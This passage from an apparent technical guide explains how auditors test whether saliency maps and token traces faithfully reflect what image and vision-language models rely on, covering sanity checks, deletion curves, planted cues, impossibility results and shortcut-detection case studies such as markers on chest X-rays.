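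*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models can report which inputs they depend on. The study gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, tasks with two inputs, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. Each model stated what it would have answered from either input alone, and the study compared these statements with the model's actual answers from each input. On the film task, models reported that only the text would have sufficed in 49% of cases, but this was true in 26%. They reported needing both inputs in 14% of cases, but actually needed both in 38%.

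Models were worse at predicting the effect of an input they hadn't received. Supplying the missing poster or summary changed the answer for 70% of films in the median test, while the median predicted rate on every task was below 10%. The wording of the request explains part of this gap. For two models, removing a hint that repeating the answer was acceptable raised the median predicted rate on the film task from 10% to 32%, but the models still underestimated how often their answers would change in most tests. The study covers whole inputs, so it tests whether a model can tell that the picture mattered, but not whether it can identify which part mattered.

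*AnswerMap* comes closer to answering that second question. It asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point at an object and checked whether various maps had high values at that point. An agreement score of 0.5 means the map ranks the point no higher than a random place. A separate test used only questions the model had answered correctly. It covered the parts of the image in the top eighth of each map with grey and asked the question again.

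| Map | Agreement with the model's own pointing | Answers changed, questions about text in photographs | Answers changed, questions about everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53% | 22% |
| Covering one square at a time | 0.65 | 49% | 18% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's simpler method | 0.66 | 37% | 17% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% | 3% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8% | 5% |

AnswerMap divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip on its own, and asks whether the object is in it. Each square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times that for its column. This takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for covering each of the 64 squares in turn, and needs no access to the weights. However, showing a strip alone tests where the model recognises the object, which is a different question from why it gave its original answer. Good agreement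 between the scores and the model's pointing may show only that two self-reports are consistent. The deletion results are better evidence that the original answer depended on the region.

So the model's pointing and a map can agree fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the map. The poor score for attention is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the brightest token in Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer fell on the object in 82% of images. Sinks can't explain much of the gap, because a handful of bright tokens barely changes the pointed place's rank among all the others. The two studies used different images and may have recorded the attention of different words.

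An auditor should treat a model's written explanation as a prediction to test. If the model wrote that it flagged a student because of the object in her left hand, the auditor should cover that object and ask for a new answer, then restore it, cover an equally large area elsewhere and ask again. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no" only when the object is covered, the explanation was right about that frame.

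## Testing whether a trace is faithful

An auditor checks whether a trace is faithful by running tests that an unfaithful trace would probably fail, because nobody has an independent list of what the model's output depends on to compare it with. It makes sense to start with tests that can rule out a method altogether, since finer measurements are of little use if the trace has nothing to do with the model.

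### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers and computing the saliency map again. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't have shown what the trained model learned. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and compared the map with the original at each stage.

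Raw gradients and Grad-CAM maps both changed, as they should. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the raw gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model. People find such maps convincing because a bird's outline looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

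Integrated gradients and input × gradient both multiply by the pixel values, so the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their scores still gave an order similar to the original, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. For example, if four patches score 4, 3, −2 and −1 before randomisation and −4, 3, 2 and −1 after it, the absolute scores are identical but the rank correlation of the signed scores is −0.4. An auditor comparing maps that use one colour for both signs would miss the difference.

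A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Outside auditors rarely have the training data this requires, but they can ask the provider for the result.

Later work made the randomisation test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images, and that both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed a modified version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, but it cautions that results depend on how the random numbers are drawn. Researchers still use the test. Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to HiT, their model whose logit is a sum over patches, and found that the maps after randomisation had a low rank correlation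 with the original maps.

Failing the randomisation test is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence that a trace is faithful. A program that returned fresh noise on every call would pass, because its map would always change, though fixing the random seed would reveal the problem. The stage at which the map changes is also worth recording. Attention rollout doesn't use the final classifier matrix, so randomising that matrix changes every logit but leaves the rollout map unchanged.

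### Deletion and insertion curves

Next the auditor checks whether the highly ranked patches affect the class score. She records the score as she covers the patches from the highest-ranked down (the deletion curve), and again as she reveals them in the same order on a blank image (the insertion curve). A low deletion curve and a high insertion curve suggest that the trace is faithful.

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives these pneumonia scores for one film. The last two columns are averages over many random orders of the patches.

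| Share of patches covered or revealed | Deletion | Insertion | Random deletion | Random insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The area under a curve sums it up in one number. Joining the points with straight lines, each end point counts half:

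$$\text{deletion} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{insertion} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.05}{2} + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.90 + \tfrac{0.90}{2}\right) \approx 0.73$$

Both random curves have an area of 0.44. The areas match because covering a random quarter of the patches leaves a random three quarters visible, which makes the two curves mirror images when the filler is the same. The trace beats chance by 0.21 on deletion and 0.29 on insertion. Its deletion area of 0.23 means very little without the random baseline, since any deletion order gives a low area on a film where the model's prediction is easily disrupted. The filler also affects the areas, as the earlier comparison of mean colour and blur on ViT-Base showed.

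Published comparisons often leave out the random order, which is a mistake. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten attribution methods on three vision transformers using four common deletion scores, and found that maps of random noise did about as well as some respected methods, and sometimes better. In one photograph of a linnet, covering the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, from raw attention or from noise.

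Ranking single pixels may be part of the reason. Covering a random 10% of pixels damages about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch, so the whole image becomes unnatural. An auditor of token traces should shuffle whole patches for a fairer comparison.

The ranking of methods also depended on the order in which pixels were covered. Integrated gradients did best on the three scores that cover the top-ranked pixels first and worst on the fourth, which covers the bottom-ranked pixels first. With the same filler, covering from the bottom up produces the same images as an insertion curve, in reverse order. This is a good reason to report both the deletion and insertion areas, not just their difference.

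### Covering each group on its own

Deletion curves are cumulative. By the time the auditor covers the lowest-ranked patches, the rest of the image has already gone, so the curve can't show what those patches would have done by themselves. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed a score called SaCo. It sorts the pixels by rank into $K$ groups of equal size and covers each group separately with the image's mean colour. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total credit $s$ also lowers the model's confidence at least as much, the difference in credit counts in the trace's favour, and otherwise it counts against:

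$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

Suppose three groups have credits of 6, 3 and 1, and lower the confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Each pair adds its difference in credit if the group with more credit lowers the confidence more, and subtracts it otherwise. The first group lowers the confidence more than the second (+3) and the third (+5), but the second lowers it less than the third (−2). The sum is 6 out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.6. A perfect order scores 1, and random maps score 0 on average.

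On ImageNet with ten groups, scores averaged over the three models were modest. The simpler method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf scored highest, at 0.46, followed by rollout at 0.25, raw last-layer attention at 0.18 and integrated gradients at 0.16. Adding gradients to last-layer attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38, a larger gain than rollout achieved by combining the layers without gradients. This fits the earlier argument against plain attention maps.

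The number of groups affects the ranking, though. ATTCAT came sixth of ten methods with five groups and second with twenty. SaCo also measures only agreement with removal, one group at a time, so it is a poor test of a trace meant to report something else. In the hospital example, covering either the marker or the printed name alone lowers the model's score by only 0.05. A trace that credits both would therefore get a lower SaCo score, even though crediting both is correct if the question is which patches could trigger the alert.

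### Small changes to the image

A trace is hard to defend in an appeal if adding imperceptible noise to the film changes it completely. To test for this, the auditor can make, say, 20 slightly altered copies of the image, check that the logits have barely moved, and compute the trace for each. The auditor needs to check the logits because the trace should change if the prediction does.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured stability with a score called Max-Sensitivity, based on the largest change in the map over a few altered copies. Lower is more stable. They also measured how concentrated each map was, on a scale where an even map scores 0. These are their averages for ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches:

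| Method | Max-Sensitivity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| RISE | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.18 | 0.59 |

The three most stable methods tested on this model also gave the three flattest maps. A map that gave every patch the same score would be perfectly stable but useless, so a stability test can count against a trace but can't show that it is faithful.

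Averages can also mislead. Grad-CAM++ uses a ratio of higher derivatives whose denominator can come close to zero when every token attends to every other. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had a median score of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, and its worst image scored 523. Plain Grad-CAM scored 0.27 in the same rerun, against 1.94 in the table, because the rerun used a different implementation. The record should therefore include the software and the layer that the map came from, as well as the name of the method.

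### Planting a known answer

These tests all work without a known correct trace, but an auditor can also create a task where the correct trace is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* built images that each contained a digit and a shape, then trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape in the same images. A faithful map therefore had to highlight a different object for each model. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they differed visibly from those of a random model.

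That result is about methods tested on small models built for the purpose. For a deployed model, it is better to plant the cue in the image. The auditor pastes a marker into films that lack one and keeps the films on which the pneumonia score jumps, say from 0.20 to 0.85. Nothing else has changed, so the marker caused the jump, and a useful trace of the altered film should rank the marker's patches near the top. She should also paste in an object of the same size and brightness that doesn't change the score, such as a blank metal disc. If the trace highlights the disc as well, it is responding to bright objects.

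She has to use the same baseline in this test as in the real audit. If she runs integrated gradients on the altered film with the original film as the baseline, the test is worthless, because the films differ only at the marker and the formula automatically gives the marker all the credit.

Planted cues are the most convincing evidence on this list because the auditor knows what caused the prediction. But she can plant only the cues she has thought of, and a method that finds a pasted marker may still miss a cue spread thinly over the lungs.

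### Thirteen methods on eight models

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a preprint of August 2026, is the broadest test of whether an auditor with little time can rely on a method that did well in a published comparison. It applies 13 methods to eight image models on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which each object has an exact outline. The models are ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-B/16, and six newer designs that restrict, combine or replace ordinary attention. Every map explains the class the model predicted.

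The main measure of localisation is the Pointing Game. A map scores a hit if its highest pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. ImageNet objects are large and mostly central, so a random point hits the box 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total score, or "energy", that falls within the object's exact outline, which is 18% for a random map.

| Model | Attention | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy on object | VarGrad, energy on object |
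|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | All tokens | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | Local blocks and a wide grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

(VarGrad scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image.)

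Grad-CAM's pointing score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is worse than a random point. EfficientViT-B2 replaces softmax attention with a linear formula that needs less compute. This spreads information more evenly over the final feature map, so Grad-CAM's peak lands in the wrong place. Even on the models with perfect pointing scores, only 51% to 60% of the energy lies on the object, so those scores are less impressive than they look. None of the six gradient and Grad-CAM methods for which the benchmark computed energy exceeds 60% on any model. The benchmark has no energy figures for occlusion, RISE or AttnLRP.

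To test whether the ranking of methods on one model predicts their ranking on another, the researchers correlated the methods' pointing ranks for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. A supplier who cites a method's results on ResNet-50 to defend it therefore gives an auditor of a transformer little evidence about how well the method works on that model.

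The benchmark's standard faithfulness test, faithfulness correlation, was its least helpful part. The test covers a small set of pixels, records the change in output, repeats this 20 times, and correlates the changes with the credit the map gave to the covered pixels. The average correlations ran from −0.07 to 0.09. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the models, gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time.

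This does not show that all the methods are equally faithful. Each run covered 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half of one percent, which may hardly change the model's output. With 20 runs, correlations between unrelated lists of numbers would vary by about 0.23 from image to image, and the benchmark found a typical spread of 0.234. The single-image scores are therefore about as noisy as they would be if the map had no connection with the output. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This puts the signed methods, including AttnLRP and integrated gradients, at a disadvantage.

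The averages are less likely to be noise than the paper suggests. Over 1,000 independent images, chance should move an average by only about 0.007, and some averages are several times further from zero than that. A sounder conclusion is that no method was consistently better across the eight models with these settings.

Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. They used one random seed and one configuration of each metric. The models range from roughly 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could explain some of the differences between designs. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token that attends to all the patches, which the other models lack, and the AttnLRP software has no rules for the other transformers' kinds of attention. None of the models is as large as the DINOv2 models in which registers take over from patches, and the images are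 photographs of everyday objects, not X-rays. The benchmark is a weak basis for choosing a particular method, but it gives good reason to test whichever method is used on the model under audit.

### When a map on the object is bad news

The benchmark uses energy on the object as its "localization metric of record" and suggests using localisation where faithfulness tests fail. Many papers reason similarly. For example, Wu and colleagues, who introduced TokenTM, present its object-centred maps as a merit and describe maps that highlight the background as misleading.

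For an audit, judging a trace by its localisation score is close to backwards. Suppose the X-ray classifier takes most of its pneumonia score from the marker in the corner of the film. A faithful trace would give most of the credit to that corner and score terribly, while a method that always highlights the middle of the chest would score very well. A provider that picked its method by localisation score would then, in good faith, choose the one most likely to hide the classifier's reliance on the marker.

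A reasonable defence of this score is that models that classify photographs well must often use the object, so over 1,000 photographs a faithful method should highlight objects more often than a broken one. A score below chance, such as Grad-CAM's 0.55, suggests that something has gone wrong. The defence is weaker for high scores, because ordinary models also use backgrounds, as the earlier experiment with birds on misleading backgrounds showed. A map of the ordinary bird classifier with all its energy on the bird would be wrong for many images. If a method puts 58% of its energy on the object, that number does not show how much of the other 42% is the method's error and how much is the model's use of the scene.

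The disagreement is about whether anyone knows, independently, what the model used. The outlines in ImageNet-S are ground truth for where the object is, but they show what the model used only in a planted test, where the object in the outline is known to have caused the answer. In that test, localisation and faithfulness coincide, so the score measures both. In an ordinary audit, the share of credit on the lungs is a finding about the film, to be checked like any other, and it should not influence the choice of method.

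### A limit on what scores can show

Some errors can't be fixed by choosing a better method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

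The trouble is easiest to see with a single feature. Let the brightness of the marker run from 0 (black, the baseline) to 1 (its value on the film), and take three models that respond to it differently:

| Marker's brightness | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attribution score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
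| Fall in output if the marker is slightly darker (0.9) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. Models A and B therefore get the same score, even though slightly darkening the marker has no effect on one model and eliminates the other's prediction. Model C gets a score of zero even though it depends on the marker.

The theorem makes this general. Suppose an auditor wants to decide from a feature's score whether the model responds to changes in that feature near its actual value. Her sensitivity is the probability, in the worst case, that she catches a model that does respond. Her specificity is the probability, again in the worst case, that she clears one that doesn't. Then

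$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which somebody who never looked at the trace could achieve by tossing a coin. If she guarantees to catch 90% of the guilty models, she can guarantee to clear no more than 10% of the innocent ones.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the auditor cares about. A black baseline normally satisfies this. Second, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions that behave as required near the image and change slope freely farther away, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. If the auditor knew that the model was linear, the theorem wouldn't apply, and nearly any method would give her the right answer.

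The result is narrower than its title suggests. It doesn't cover raw gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues show to be reliable for sufficiently small changes, or methods that are neither complete nor linear, though a method isn't good just because the theorem doesn't cover it. It also applies only to changes that stop short of the baseline. If the auditor blacks out the marker completely, models A and B both lose 0.80, which matches the score. This match can fail when patches interact, as it did with the marker and the printed name. Finally, the result describes the worst case over all possible models, and training might produce only well-behaved ones.

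Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable in practice and found little evidence that they are. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then used the attributions to guess whether an output would rise or fall with a feature and whether it was sensitive to that feature. On the three image datasets, every method, including gradients, performed close to random guessing. However, the features were single pixels in small images, such as handwritten digits. A 256-pixel patch that contains a whole marker is a much larger feature, so the experiment doesn't establish how badly token traces perform.

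A newer preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring patches usually are. The argument depends on there being several equally good models that rely on different features, and its worked examples are decision trees and a form of linear regression. The result matters less for an auditor tracing one fixed model than for a provider who retrains monthly and expects the same ranking each time.

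### What a direct test can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask about the model, then querying it to find the answer. This always works in principle, and they calculate how many queries it takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, five random queries have a 92% chance of finding such an effect, with no false alarms, according to their formula. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A real network's output can also change much faster than its input, which raises the number further.

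An auditor usually needs to know only whether the score depends on the marker being there, not whether any small change to the marker could matter. She can test this by running each film through the model with the marker and again with filler in its place, which takes 400 runs for 200 films. The result applies only to that marker, that filler and those films, but it doesn't rely on a theory of attribution.

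Another option is to build the question into the method. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a language model's internal parts by directly minimising a user-defined loss, and argue that the theorem doesn't apply to such a method. The argument seems right, although the ranking is then only as relevant as the loss is to the question being asked.

Traces are still useful because an auditor can't directly test every combination of patches and has to choose which ones to try. A trace that passes its tests can help the auditor decide where to start, such as the corner of the film.

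### A rule for reporting

A trace should go into an audit report only together with its test results on the same model, each beside the result for a random trace where one exists, and the finding should claim no more than the direct test showed. For the X-ray classifier, the entry might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Trace | AttnLRP, logit for "pneumonia", software version and seed on file |
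| Random weights | Signed rank correlation with the original trace: 0.04 after the last block |
| Deletion and insertion areas | 0.23 and 0.73; random patch order 0.44 and 0.44; mean colour as filler |
| Stability | Median rank correlation 0.91 over 20 noisy copies; no logit moved by more than 0.05 |
| Planted marker | Among the top five patches on 46 of 50 films; a random trace would manage about 1 |
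| Direct test | Covering the marker: 0.90 → 0.35. Covering an equal area elsewhere: 0.90 → 0.88 |

The finding for this entry is that covering the marker lowered the pneumonia score on this film from 0.90 to 0.35. Nobody tested the broader claim that the model relies on the marker instead of the lungs.

Bad results belong in the table too. If the trace had found the planted marker on only 20 of the 50 films, the auditor could still use the trace to look for features the model might be using. But she would have to print the 20-in-50 figure beside every map, because a map with no credit on the marker would be poor evidence that the model didn't use it.

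## Turning traces into audit findings

A tested trace supports a statement about one prediction. An auditor usually has to say something about the model, for example that a hospital's metal marker raises its pneumonia scores, how often this happens and by how much. To get there she treats the traces as leads and tests what they suggest on other images:

1. Draw a random sample of predictions from the operator's records.
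2. Replay each prediction and compute its trace, with the same method and settings throughout.
3. Group similar traces.
4. State a suspected cue precisely enough for a test to refute it. "The model uses the corner" is too vague, but "a metal marker in the upper left corner raises the pneumonia score" will do.
5. Change that cue, and as little else as possible, in new images.
6. Measure how far the predictions change, and compare this with the effect of a control edit of the same size.
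7. Report the effect, its uncertainty and the suspicions that failed.

Step 5 needs new images because the marker happened to stand out in the films that first suggested it as a cue. Covering it in those films would show whether it affected the model's predictions on them, but would probably overstate its effect across the hospital's films in general.

### How many traces to read

If a cue drives 2% of predictions, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen traces include at least one such case is

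$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

For 150 traces this comes to 95%. A handy approximation is that the auditor needs 3 divided by the share she wants to catch.

| Share of predictions the cue drives | Traces for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor still has to recognise a case when she sees it. Suppose the trace highlights the cue in 92% of the films where it matters, and a reviewer notices a highlighted cue half the time. The chance of spotting the cue in any given film is then 0.02 × 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.92%, so 150 traces give only a 75% chance of at least one sighting. A single sighting is also easy to dismiss as a fluke. Even if the reviewer recognised every case, 150 traces would have only a 58% chance of including three or more, and raising that to 95% would take 313 traces.

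She can measure the recognition rate by slipping 20 films with a planted cue into the reviewer's pile and counting how many the reviewer flags. The reviewer must not expect the cue, or the rate will come out too high.

A simple random sample is often inefficient. Suppose one hospital supplies 10% of the films, and its marker drives 20% of the model's predictions on those films and none elsewhere. The marker then drives 2% of all predictions, so a random sample of 150 films from the whole service would contain about three cases, while 150 films from that hospital alone would contain about 30. It therefore makes sense to sample each hospital separately and weight the results by volume. The sample should also include films with no alert, since a cue can suppress alerts as well as cause them.

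### Grouping the traces

The best-known early case of a trace exposing a spurious cue is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper compares two classifiers that both recognised horses accurately in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For a neural network, the relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider. For a Fisher vector classifier, an older design, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag that researchers had overlooked.

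Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Removing the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) saves auditors from reading every relevance map by hand. It shrinks the maps to a common size and groups them by spectral clustering. In a simple version, the software links each map to those most like it and forms the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate groups. For six maps that form two unconnected triangles, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real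 groups have a few links between them, which turns some of the zeros into small positive values. The auditor therefore counts the eigenvalues before the first large jump.

On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups of traces: a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also showed that the neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding that the software added at the borders to make each picture square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

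The tag formed two groups because it was in a different place in upright and wide pictures. Grouping by location can therefore split a cue across several groups if its position varies, as with a marker that technicians put wherever there is room. For such cues, the auditor can instead crop the top-ranked patches from each film and group the crops by appearance.

### Changing the cue

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied much the same approach to chest X-rays. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been built, taking positive and negative films from different sources. The 408 positives came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negatives came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. On films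 from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the film, and laterality markers (the letters that show which side is left or right). DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the markers affected predictions by swapping them between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. Putting a marker from a positive film on a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. The pasting itself could have caused both changes, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect.

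They also tested the patient's position by moving the collarbone region to the top border of the film, which raised the predicted odds. Covering patches would have been a poor test here because the cue was the position of the shoulders, not their visibility.

In both of their datasets, positioning differed between positive and negative films in a similar way, so a network could use it and still do well on outside films. This also weakens the common defence that a model can't be relying on spurious cues if it works at a second hospital.

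For the marker in the running example, the auditor might take 200 new films that all show it, 80 of which triggered an alert (the figures are invented):

| Edit | Alerts that disappear | New alerts | Net fall in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the marker | 32 | 2 | 15 percentage points |
| Cover an equal area elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With $b$ alerts lost and $c$ gained among $n$ films, the net fall and its approximate 95% margin are

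$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 15 ± 5.3 points for the marker and 0 ± 2.4 for the control, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The margins cover only the choice of films, not the choice of filler, which the auditor should vary separately.

An auditor needs a radiologist's labels to tell whether the lost alerts were correct, since the table doesn't show this. If 25 of the 32 were true pneumonias, the marker was helping the classifier at this hospital, and the classifier would probably miss similar cases at a hospital without the marker.

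An auditor who tests 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false positive. To guard against this, she can list the cues she suspects before testing, then retest any that prove significant on another batch of films.

### Cues inherited from a shared encoder

Many image services build on a general encoder that another organisation trained on unlabelled or captioned images. If the encoder relies on a spurious cue, that can affect every service that uses it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues using BiLRP, which splits the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of features, one in each image. BiLRP doesn't require a class label, so an auditor can examine the encoder before anyone has built a classifier on it.

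For PubMedCLIP, a medical encoder, BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 films to text printed on both. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP averaged 88.6% accuracy over the two classes, but its accuracy depended on the source of the films. It got every film from one source right, but only 75.2% of the more varied films from the other, where it wrongly flagged 40% of patients without COVID-19.

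General encoders relied on other cues. The researchers trained simple classifiers on top of each encoder and measured their accuracy before and after the cue stopped being informative.

| Encoder | Task | Cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | Logo in the corner | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% |
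| Barlow Twins | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% |

The truck result is stronger evidence than the fish result because the researchers inserted a logo into every image and changed nothing else. For the fish, they kept only pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes. Those pictures may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as smaller fish, although an ordinary supervised model was generally more stable under these changes.

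If a finding concerns one service's encoder, the auditor should recommend the same test for the operator's other services that use that encoder. The cue may affect those services less, since each has its own classifier trained on top of the encoder.

### Scoring traces against outlined objects

If somebody has already drawn a box around the object in each image, software can do the first reading of the traces. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove each of the 196 patch tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. If $z_i$ is the fall for token $i$, they compare the tokens inside the box with those outside in two ways:

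$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ outside}}{\text{mean of } z_i \text{ inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{max of } z_i \text{ outside}}{\text{max of } z_i \text{ inside}}$$

The token spuriosity index (TSI) is above 1 when the tokens outside the box had more influence than those inside. A-TSI compares the average influence in each region and M-TSI compares the maximum, so the two can disagree. Suppose an object covers four patches with influences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, a watermark elsewhere fills one patch with an influence of 0.20, and every other patch has none. The average is 0.05 inside the box and 0.20/192 ≈ 0.001 outside, so A-TSI is about 0.02 and would not flag the image. M-TSI would flag it, at 0.20/0.10 = 2. Kang and colleagues recommend M-TSI in general, and it did pick out watermarked photographs in ImageNet.

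They applied both measures to the ImageNet validation set of about 50,000 photographs, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered nearly the whole picture. The three models were all ViT-B/16 but were trained differently. One learned from labels. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned without labels. DINO trained a student network to match a teacher network, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images. The table gives average scores.

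| Images | Measure | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317) | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| All three models correct (26,317) | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On the images that all three models got right, DINO's scores were little more than half the others'. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another just because they share an architecture. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the more robust model. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because it included only one model for each kind of training.

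They also conclude that models rely more on spurious features when they make mistakes. The M-TSI averages support this, but the A-TSI averages for the supervised and MAE models show the opposite. The influence scores also always concern the correct class. When a model mistakes a zebra for a horse, they show what supported "zebra" but not why the model chose "horse".

For correctly classified images, the same three classes had the highest average M-TSI in every model:

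| Class | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |

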